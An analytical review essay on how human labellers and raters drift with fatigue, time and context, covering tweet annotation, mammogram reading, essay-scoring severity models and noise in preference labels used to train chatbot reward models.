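| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases, and that no other work in between has shifted their standards.

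A simpler possibility is that the students sometimes worked together. According to the paper, each of them labelled the tweets independently, at separate times, and without access to the others' labels. Yet for a quarter of the tweets, all three students entered their labels within the same minute. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, and assuming they saw the tweets in the same order, they can't have been more than about seven tweets apart. That would be unlikely if they had each chosen their own hours, so they probably at least worked at the same time. They could then have talked about the tweets even if the software hid their labels from each other.

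The pattern in the table also fits conversation better than shared energy. Two people who label a tweet half an hour apart on the same afternoon should be in much the same state, but agreement was already down to 0.80 for gaps of 1 to 60 minutes and was no lower for gaps of up to a day. A score of 0.98 is also suspiciously high, because the researchers regard the line between negative and neutral tweets as truly ambiguous in Setswana political commentary, and being alert at the same moment wouldn't remove that ambiguity.

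None of this proves that the students conferred, and the paper doesn't discuss the possibility. But the average gap between the first and last label grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. If the students did confer, part of the decline may be because agreement started unusually high while they worked side by side, then dropped to a more normal level once they didn't. The paper recommends live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once. This would probably raise agreement, but any agreement that comes from copying makes the labels less informative, not more accurate.

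Conferring can't easily account for the longer runs of identical labels, so fatigue remains a plausible part of the explanation. But the timetable suggests it may have been the second kind of fatigue, in which the students could still concentrate but had better uses for their attention. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh lasted a month towards the end of the semester.

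### Mammograms and breaks

Reading mammograms resembles annotation, but with much more at stake. Radiologists look through a long series of images and decide which women to recall for further tests. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), cites a study of 197 radiologists as evidence that performance changes during the day. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly judged to be healthy, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

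An 11-point drop is large, but the pattern is odd for fatigue. Specificity recovered to 81.4% in the middle of the afternoon, then fell to 74.0% towards the evening, and the radiologists' ability to find cancers did not change significantly. The study compared times of day, not hours worked. It also took place in a workshop with test cases, a third of them malignant, so no real patient depended on the result.

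In real screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the opposite. They followed 360 specialists in England who read the mammograms of more than a million women, and counted how many cases each specialist had read since a break of at least 20 minutes. Over 200 cases, the specialists' cancer detection rate did not change significantly. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

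Easier cases late in the session can't explain this decline, because in half of the data two specialists read the same list in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, so it can't be explained by specialists who chose long sessions being less inclined to recall women.

The researchers think that the specialists remained equally able to recognise cancer but came to need stronger signs of it before recalling someone. Their decisions improved overall as their recall rate fell. A trainer who punishes fewer and fewer mistakes leaves the same sort of record, so a falling rate alone is not enough to show fatigue.

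A higher threshold is harmful if it causes readers to miss real cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell by about 5%. By contrast, *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports that the odds of a recall rose with every hour of the day. Radiologists' thresholds clearly shift, but there is no general rule for whether they rise or fall.

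The English data come from a randomised trial that tested whether changing the order of the cases would help. When the second specialist reads the list backwards, each person sees when fresh the cases that the other sees when tired. If fatigue were a serious problem in these sessions, the pair should then miss fewer cancers, but the trial found no such benefit.

Breaks are a more obvious remedy, but after a break the English specialists went back to recalling more women and raising more false alarms, especially if the break had been long. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already found that the recall rate at a single centre was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. A rested reader may be more alert, but may also need time to settle back into the task.

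Controlled experiments on breaks have given mixed results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention several laboratory studies in which breaks reduced the decline in vigilance and one in which they did not. In the experiment by Robison and colleagues, ten-second pauses alone did not prevent a decline. In a study of airport baggage screening, one group worked for a fixed 20 minutes at a time, while another could stop whenever they wanted within an hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats, but screeners reported being more engaged when they could choose when to stop.

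Hata and colleagues may have found so little fatigue partly because Mechanical Turk workers can stop whenever they like, whereas Mackworth's observers had to keep watching. But Hata and colleagues also cite research showing that people are poor judges of how much rest they need, so they sometimes return to work too early and do worse.

Variety might also help. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that mammograms are much more varied than a clock face, but the tasks differ in other ways too. For example, readers can look at a mammogram for as long as they need, while the clock hand moves only once. Crowdsourcing researchers have tried "micro-diversions", which interrupt repetitive work with something different. Hata and colleagues mention these as one way to keep workers on a job, though their evidence suggests that staying longer increases the number of annotations without improving their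 quality.

### When the average is flat but a worker is not

Some people get much worse within a single session. Mou and colleagues looked for examples in CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small pictures of cats, ships, lorries and so on. Each of its 2,571 annotators labelled 200 pictures in a row, with ten attention checks mixed in. Their average accuracy was 94.9%.

Mou and colleagues compared each annotator's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the second 100. For 18 people, it fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks, which required at least 75% correct answers. Other annotators stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures did not cause the drop.

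With so many annotators, a few large drops will happen by luck. If everyone had a constant 95% chance of labelling each picture correctly, then by a rough calculation about one person in the group would show a drop this big. Less accurate annotators' scores vary more, so luck could account for a few of the 18 drops, but probably not most of them.

The individual curves also look too abrupt for luck:

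- **Annotator 454** was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. This person failed the attention checks, with six out of ten correct.
- **Annotator 1004** dropped to about 15% accuracy between roughly the 100th and 120th pictures, then went back to normal. Random guessing would give 10%. This person got nine of the ten checks right.
- **Annotator 54** improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. This person got eight checks right.

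Exhaustion is a poor explanation for annotator 1004's results, because the annotator would have had to tire and recover within a few dozen pictures. It seems more likely that the annotator was distracted or clicked without looking for a while. Annotator 454 may have been exhausted, or may just have lost interest and wanted to finish, and accuracy would look the same in either case.

Some of these people passed the attention checks, which isn't surprising because there were only ten checks among 200 pictures, and a person could get two wrong and still pass. Someone who stopped paying attention for 20 pictures would typically meet just one check.

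Drops like these barely change the whole group's average accuracy. Even if all 18 annotators had lost 50 points in the second half of their sessions, the average would have fallen by only 0.35 points. Hata and colleagues likewise found that average accuracy for image descriptions fell by 1.3 points, while the average worker's accuracy changed by 3.3 points in one direction or the other. Some people got better while others got worse, and most of the changes cancelled out.

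Hata and colleagues suggest that employers can cut back on attention checks once they have identified good workers from their first few tasks, because the quality of their work doesn't change. That is probably right for most workers, and it saves money. But annotator 454 would have passed any test based on the first 100 pictures, and an employer who then stopped checking would have accepted all the later work.

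## Changes in the strength of ratings

A rater who responds to every item can still give weaker ratings over time. On a scale from −4 to +4, the same good move might get +3 in the first ten minutes and +1 an hour later, so an agent that learns from the size of ratings gets a third of the reward.

### Three patterns

Suppose a rater gives three recorded moves +4, +2 and 0. If the same moves later get +2, 0 and −2, the average has dropped by two points but the gaps between the moves are the same. Exam researchers call this a change in severity, because the rater has become stricter. If the later ratings are instead +3, +2 and +1, the average is unchanged but the spread has halved. In a third pattern, praise for a move shrinks as the agent learns to make it, as the advantage predicts.

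A rater may grow stricter because they are tired and irritable. An alert rater may also grow stricter because their standards have risen or because they have only now learned how good the items can be.

Bunched ratings fit fatigue better, because the middle of the scale, like repeating the same label, is a safe choice for someone who has stopped looking closely. But a satisfied rater may give everything +2 because it all seems good enough, and a rater with a deliberate strategy may save the ends of the scale for special cases. Ratings also bunch when the items become more alike, which can happen as an agent stops making terrible moves.

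Praise that shrinks as the agent improves fits policy-dependent feedback, but a rater who was simply getting tired could produce the same curve.

### The same robot clips, rated twice

Researchers can rule out a change in the items by showing people the same ones again. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked 90 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement. Half gave binary feedback ("good" or "bad"), and half gave scalar feedback (a number from 0 to 10).

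The second 100 clips were identical to the first 100, but the researchers didn't tell anyone. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand didn't notice the repetition. The table shows how often people agreed with their own earlier ratings. The last column gives the agreement expected from someone who picked every rating at random, with all options equally likely.

| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Average self-agreement | Random ratings |
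|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| Scalar | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scalar | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scalar | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scalar feedback is about as consistent as binary feedback if small mismatches are ignored. Allowing a two-point difference is less generous than it may sound, because a rater who answers at random would still agree with themselves less often on the scalar scale than on the binary one.

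The average rating also changed by more than 5% of the scale (half a point for scalar feedback) for 74 of the 90 people, rising for 48 and falling for 26. The robot did exactly the same things in both halves of the task, which took about half an hour in total, so these people can't have been responding to an improvement.

The researchers suggest that ratings rose because people had expected the robot to do well at such an easy task. If so, they may have lowered their expectations after watching it fail in three of its six attempts. That would be a kind of policy-dependent feedback in which the rater's beliefs about a fixed policy change. Bored workers might also have clicked higher numbers without much thought, and the study has no separate measure of attention.

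### Making scalar feedback useful

People also used the scale very differently. On average, a scalar rater's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scalar raters. If someone gives poor moves a 6 and good moves a 9, a program that treats every score above 5 as praise will miss that person's criticism.

Yu and colleagues designed a method called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to deal with this. It sorts each person's scores into praise and criticism, then decides how much weight each one should get:

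1. It labels each of the first 20 scores positive if it is above the person's average, and negative otherwise.
2. It adds each new score to whichever group makes the positive and negative groups differ most. It measures the difference by how far the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other.
3. It gives a score more weight if it lies on the far side of its group's average, away from the other group, and less if it lies on the near side.
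4. If a new score could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest positive score into the negative group and the highest negative score into the positive group, except where the new score is itself the one that would move.

The researchers then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Results could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored on average 4.22 points higher than those trained on binary feedback, and 5.12 points higher than those trained on the scalar scores with 5 subtracted. Without STEADY, scalar feedback did slightly worse than binary feedback.

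STEADY also did 6.07 points better than a method that compared each score with the average of the last 20. Such a moving average adapts to a rater who becomes stricter, but it can make an ordinary good score count as criticism after a run of very good ones.

STEADY handles differences between people better than changes within one person. It keeps old scores in its two groups, so if a rater becomes much stricter halfway through, it may start to group good moves with earlier mediocre ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was short and did not address longer-term changes.

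### How exam researchers measure severity

Exam researchers have a well-developed way to measure such changes, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on who reads the essay or on which day. Their most widely used tool is the many-facet Rasch model. In a version that allows for time, the chance of a higher score depends on four things:

ln(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = 1.7 × (quality − difficulty − severity − step *k*)

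The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an answer gets score *k* rather than the score just below it. Quality is how good the student's work is, and difficulty is how hard the question is. Severity is how strict the rater is, and the model accounts for time by giving severity a separate value for each period of marking. The last term, the step, is how hard it is to get from one particular score to the next.

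*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2023) applies a model of this kind to essays by 134 Japanese university students. All the essays answered the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not affect the scores. Ten raters scored every essay from 1 to 5 over four days, and each rater read them in a different random order. The model assumes that a rater's severity on one day is probably close to what it was the day before, so it doesn't treat a few odd scores as a big change.

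To test the model, Uto asked five more raters to mark in unusual ways. The table shows estimated severity for three of them and for the ordinary rater who changed most between the first and last days. Higher numbers mean stricter marking.

| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Told to become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
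| Told to use mainly scores 2, 3 and 4 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Ordinary rater with the largest change | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The first rater's severity rose by 1.51, which under the formula divides the odds of each higher score by about 13 for an essay of the same quality. The ordinary rater became more lenient, which roughly doubled those odds. The other nine ordinary raters changed by 0.22 or less between the first and last days, some in each direction, so the group's average barely changed.

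The rater who mostly avoided the ends of the scale has almost constant severity, so a check on severity alone would miss this habit. The model captures it through the steps. However, Uto lets the steps differ between raters but not between days, so the model can identify someone who always bunches their scores but isn't designed to detect someone who starts on the third day.

The model must also distinguish strict marking from poor work. In Uto's study, the essays were in random order, so their quality was about the same each day. But an agent's behaviour usually improves during training, so a rater who becomes stricter at the same pace could give it the same scores throughout.

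### Hours and days of marking

Raters' severity can drift in different directions. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) tracked essay raters over five successive periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. The raters' team leaders were receiving reports on severity and passing them on, which may have contributed to the drift. Some of the change could also be due to chance, since raters who look unusually strict at first partly by luck will tend to look more typical later.

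Changes in how strictly raters score can have little effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes 2019 research in which essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved students' scaled scores by less than one point, on tests whose scales covered 432 to 582 points.

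A change in severity is different from a loss of accuracy, which researchers can measure if they already know the correct score. *A Study on The Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters When Scoring Speaking Responses* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four work schedules, which differed in the length of the working day and of each uninterrupted session. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings from the TOEFL English test, 5,446 of which had a correct score assigned in advance. Their accuracy was high overall but not uniform.

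University marking shows a clearer trend. Pei, Wang and Li's *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* studied records from Canvas, software that universities use to collect and mark assignments. Work that graders marked later got lower scores and more negative, less polite comments. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* reports a difference of 3 to 4 points out of 100.

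Canvas lists students by surname, so graders usually reach the end of the alphabet last, and students with surnames there got lower marks. When graders worked backwards from Z, students with early initials got the lower marks instead, so differences in the quality of the work probably don't fully explain the pattern.

This is consistent with fatigue, but graders may also get better at spotting mistakes as they see more of them. Pei and colleagues argue that the quality of marking did fall, citing more regrade requests from students whose work was marked later. Those requests are some evidence of worse marking, but a lower mark gives students a reason to complain even if it is accurate.

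A much smaller study, *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), found no such trend. Students graded 8 to 12 projects per session. The researchers had expected them to be generous at first and then spread out their scores, possibly to avoid extra questions asking them to compare projects. But the shares of "Outstanding" and "Very Good" grades did not change significantly with the order of the projects (p = 0.23 and p = 0.26, respectively). With so few projects, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points, and graders had little time to get tired.

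### The effect of the previous item

A rating can also depend on what the rater has just seen. An average essay may look weak after an excellent one, which psychologists call a contrast effect.

In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) showed this by asking 50 people to rate the size of ten circles, one at a time, from 1 to 10 relative to all the circles they would see. Half saw five small circles followed by five large ones, and rated the large ones 8.99 on average. The other half saw the five large circles twice, and rated them only 6.78 the second time.

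On the first viewing, this second group had rated the same circles 7.94. Their ratings became more accurate as they dropped, although the drop looks like growing strictness. They saw only those five sizes, so the correct average was 5.5. Because the instructions asked for relative ratings, this is weaker evidence about people who are trying to apply a fixed standard.

In another experiment, 240 people rated five circles in every possible order. Average ratings for the different sizes were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end, probably because people avoided extreme ratings until they knew what else was coming. Learning the range of items therefore tends to spread ratings out, so if a rater's scores bunch together as the session goes on, the cause is probably something else, such as fatigue or items that have become more alike.

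The previous item can also have the opposite effect. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) analysed 146,727 essay scores, each out of 20, that 88 raters gave over five days in a Chinese exam. Scores moved towards the ones before them, an effect called assimilation. An essay that followed nine high scores got about 1.79 points more than a similar essay that followed none. Nine high scores in a row were very rare, but having four high scores among the previous nine, rather than one, still added about 0.6 points.

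The system distributed the essays at random, so good essays are unlikely to have come in groups. But slow changes in severity could produce some of the same pattern, because a rater who was lenient for an hour would give several high scores close together.

Zhao and colleagues think assimilation is more likely when raters lack the energy or motivation to compare items carefully. The effect was weaker in more experienced raters, but they didn't test whether it grew as raters tired.

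As a learning agent improves, a typical good move follows better moves than it used to. Contrast would then lower the move's rating and assimilation would raise it, even if the rater's general standard hadn't changed. It would be easy to mistake a drop caused by contrast for a response to the agent's improvement.

### Three ways to get from +3 to +1

Suppose a trainer's rating of a good move has fallen from +3 to +1. Here are three possible reasons:

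- The trainer has become stricter and now takes two points off everything.
- The trainer has narrowed the scale and now gives every move a third of its old rating.
- The trainer rates by the advantage. The move is still worth 10, but what the agent achieves on average in that situation has risen from 7 to 9, so the improvement has shrunk from 3 to 1.

Showing the trainer the good move again can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating two other moves can. One is a mediocre move, worth 7, from the same situation. The other is a good move from a different situation, where the agent hasn't improved.

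| Repeated move | First rating | Stricter trainer | Narrowed scale | Smaller improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move, same situation | +3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mediocre move, same situation | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Good move, different situation | +3 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

The rating of the mediocre move shows whether the trainer has narrowed the scale, and the rating of the good move from elsewhere shows whether the trainer has become stricter or is responding to improvement. This works only if the trainer judges the clips as the agent's current behaviour. A trainer who recognises an old clip may judge it by the standards they used then and give it the original +3 again.

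Repeating a single clip isn't enough to detect a change, because ratings are too noisy. In the robot study, about 42% of repeated scalar ratings differed by at least two points, although its scale was slightly longer. Noise can also make it look as if the rater has started using a narrower range of the scale. If the experimenter repeats only clips of moves that got very high ratings, some of those ratings will have been high by luck, so the second ratings will tend to be lower.

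Exam boards face a similar choice when they select old answers for raters to rescore as a check for drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes selecting equal numbers of answers from each score, selecting in proportion to how common each score was, or mixing the two. If most early ratings were +3, a proportional selection would contain few mediocre moves, which are needed to identify a narrowed scale.

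To check for contrast, the experimenter can show the good move twice late in the session, once after an excellent move and once after a poor one. If contrast caused the drop, the rating should be higher after the poor move.

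## Preference labels that get noisier as models improve

Chatbot developers often rely on pairwise comparisons, which leave no missing responses to interpret. A bare choice also has no strength that could decline over time, so fatigue can only make the choices more random or more habitual, as when someone keeps picking the longer answer without reading it.

### How choices train a reward model

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of its chat models, describes a typical procedure. Raters wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and picked one. They also marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure", but even an unsure rater had to choose. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and used them to train reward models. For each pair, training tries to reduce

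loss = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Here σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model already scores the chosen answer well above the other one, and large when it scores the chosen answer well below. If the model scores one answer 2 points higher and a rater picks the other by mistake, training adjusts the scores about seven times as strongly as it would for the expected choice. A few careless choices on easy pairs can therefore seriously distort the reward model.

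Meta also trained the reward model to score two answers further apart when the rater had called one "significantly better". These strength labels can drift like any other rating.

Some systems do let people decline to choose. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for a tie. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 57,477 votes from the site, of which 31% were ties. Many of the visitors who chose a tie would probably have picked more or less at random if they had been forced to choose.

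### Close answers or a careless rater

The loss formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to describe choices between two options. With a term added for the rater, the probability of picking the better output is

P = σ(*b* × *d*)

Here *d* is the quality gap between the two outputs, and *b* is the rater's sharpness, or how strongly that gap affects the choice. When *b* is zero, the choice is random. P, the reliability of the label, depends on both the pair and the rater.

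| Situation | Sharpness *b* | Quality gap *d* | *b* × *d* | Chance of picking the better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rater, clear difference | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Alert rater, close outputs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Tired rater, clear difference | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The last two rows would produce the same data. In both, two raters would agree only 53% of the time, down from 79% in the first row. Both would also require the same number of labels to identify the better output reliably. When each rater is right with probability 0.88, a majority vote of three finds the better output about 96% of the time. At 0.62, it takes more than 40 raters to reach 95%.

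A rater's choices depend only on the product of *b* and *d*, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has shrunk or the rater has become less sharp. Collecting more choices would give a more precise estimate of the product but wouldn't separate its parts. Xing proves a more general version of this result, which also allows for habits such as favouring the first answer, and distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". A hidden difference is large but takes effort to find, as when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading. A 50–50 split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that nobody noticed what was wrong with one of them.

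Comparing raters with each other partly solves this problem. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) jointly estimate a sharpness for each worker and a quality score for each item. Doubling every quality score and halving every worker's sharpness would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so they fix the scale of the scores by convention. Their method can then estimate how sharp workers are relative to each other. But it gives each worker a single value for the whole job, which would average their sharpness over a fresh morning and a tired afternoon.

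### When fatigue changes the ranking

Ordinary reward model training has no term for sharpness. In the tired rater's case, it would learn a gap of 0.5 instead of 2. If raters were equally tired for every pair, all the gaps would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would survive. Uneven attention is more harmful, as one of Xing's examples shows. Three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. With one of the settings Xing considers, 100 comparisons of each pair would give roughly these results:

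| Comparison | Wins for the better answer | Wins for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

The majority is right every time. But when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. A has 120 and B has 128, so B ranks first. This could happen if raters compared B with C in the morning and judged A's pairs when they were tired.

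Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in the Chatbot Arena votes. If a single quality score per model explained the votes, preferences around any loop of models (A over B, B over C, C over A) would cancel out, apart from chance. About 4.2% of the variation in preferences did not fit any such set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but Xing acknowledges that combining votes from people with different tastes on different prompts would too.

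### Do comparisons get harder?

As a model improves, it gives fewer bad answers, and raters more often have to choose between two good ones. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches, using newer versions of the model as they became available. Over 14 batches, raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal.

A shrinking quality gap would produce this pattern, and so would raters who grew tired and started ticking "unsure" because it was easier. Meta also added raters during the project and the existing ones gained practice, which further complicates the comparison. But the model was clearly improving over this period, so answers closer in quality are the more natural explanation.

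Near-equal pairs produce less predictable labels. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure. Raters also agreed with each other less on similar answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". There were 75 repeats in total, so this difference could be due to chance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that qualified raters struggled to stay consistent when comparing complex, high-quality responses.

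An earlier experiment tested whether people guide an agent less well as it approaches its goal. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, they showed people 200 pairs of clips and asked which clip in each pair was the better example of the task. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. People could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with a synthetic labeller, a program that always chose the clip that scored higher on the task's built-in reward function.

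The table shows the agents' average performance as a share of what an agent achieved when it trained directly on the built-in reward.

| Task | People, up to the last round | Synthetic, up to the last round | People, after the last round | Synthetic, after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

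People did as well as the program until the last round of feedback, at step 190,000. The agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on their existing reward models, and those trained with human labels fell behind. In a separate test of the first round, when the clips looked mostly random, human labels had produced better agents on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labelling becomes harder for people as the behaviour gets close to the target.

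Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because participants gave 138 labels on average and could stop whenever they liked. But the evidence that labelling became harder is mixed. Agreement between participants rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, and the paper says at one point that this suggests the task "becomes easier". Standing had the largest gap in performance, yet participants agreed with each other most on that task by the end, and their match with the synthetic labels rose slightly in the late rounds.

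The comparison also favoured the synthetic labels, because the researchers measured performance with the reward function that had produced them. A person with a slightly different idea of how to stand well would have trained a lower-scoring agent, however carefully they chose. In one case, the figure that people had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground. The experiment shows that human labels can become inadequate near the end of training, but perhaps more because of what people were looking for than because their choices were noisy.

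Developers sometimes discard close pairs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the Llama 3 models only on pairs where the rater had called the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better". This removes many noisy labels, but close pairs can still be useful. When Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the agents did worse on standing and walking than agents trained on a random 100.

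### Labels without an opinion

A choice can also be close to random because the rater has no preference. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points.

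In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt and the answer were exactly the same both times. The researchers sorted these by their likely cause:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The content gave the person little to have an opinion about. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases).** The person seems to have formed a view on the spot, and formed a different one the next time. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
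- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases).** The rater seems to have misread or misunderstood the task. One gave 47 and 1 to an answer that just repeated the prompt.
- **A real but unsettled view (1 case).**

The 57% figure covers only the 44 cases where the scores had already differed by 15 points or more, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all preference labels are empty. The sorting also relied partly on content, so the finding that inconsistent scores for greetings were always non-attitudes is nearly true by definition. Both datasets in the study contain scores, not pairwise choices, and a person who can't give "Hi there!" a stable score out of 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude reply.

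Careless reading could produce the same inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks, but the picture-labelling data described earlier show that people can pass such checks and still stop paying attention for a while. The study also doesn't track when in a session the inconsistencies occurred. Inconsistencies caused by fatigue should become more common with time on the task, while those caused by having no opinion about greetings should be present from the start.

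Their other dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that inconsistent ratings don't cancel out. Raters judged how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers see this as a sign that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. Part of the link may be mechanical, though, because someone who gives every prompt 100 counts as perfectly consistent. Removing inconsistent raters could then leave a group that is harsher without being more careful.

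### A shift that survives averaging

A rater's state might also change which answers they prefer, and not just how consistently they choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for this. In their model, an answer's value to a rater depends on the rater's state *s*, which includes mood and attention:

P(first answer preferred, in state *s*) = σ(value of first answer in *s* − value of second answer in *s*)

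The reward model learns from the average over all the states that raters were in. If a share *f* of the labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of preferring the first answer by δ, then

average preference = *p*₀ + *f* × δ

where *p*₀ is the preference without the altered state. Suppose raters would normally split 50–50, but strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more comforting answer. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, the average is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of 0.53, not a return to 0.50. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but these all point the same way.

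Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions may also be in similar states at the same time. This doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the labels less informative. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data would be only as precise as data from about 48 independent raters.

Even a small shift can grow during training. Moving from 0.50 to 0.53 adds about 0.12 to the learned gap between the two answers. Training then pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If the penalty has strength λ, the odds of the favoured answer rise in the ideal case by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), which is more than threefold when λ is 0.1.

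Ordinary fatigue doesn't average out completely either. If half the labels come from alert raters who are right 88% of the time and half from tired raters who are right 62% of the time, average accuracy settles at 75%, however many labels are collected. When fatigue only makes raters worse at telling which answer is better, it pulls preferences towards 50–50, but they still choose the better answer more often, whereas a change in what raters value can lead them to choose the worse answer more often.

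Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they offer no direct evidence that such shifts have occurred, and the numbers in their calculations are only illustrative. Their case rests mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, who do a different job but often work under similar arrangements. They predict that raters exposed to more distressing material will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. Testing this would require company records of what each rater saw and when. Their proposed pilot study examines only the outputs of public models, so it could check whether their measures of emotional style work but not whether raters' states affected training.

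### The missing measurement

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have convincingly measured how the quality of preference labels changes with hours on the task. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, comes closest to claiming such a result. Fifteen annotators each used one of three methods, with five people per method. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour for either-or choices, 0.06 for a five-point scale and 0.03 for Du's own method, which used sliders to record support and opposition.

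The paper doesn't define "quality" or report how long the sessions were. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 per hour would add up to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe for a choice between two options. With five people per method, a couple of unusually tired or careless annotators could explain the differences. The comparison is weak evidence that fatigue affects preference labels, and it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

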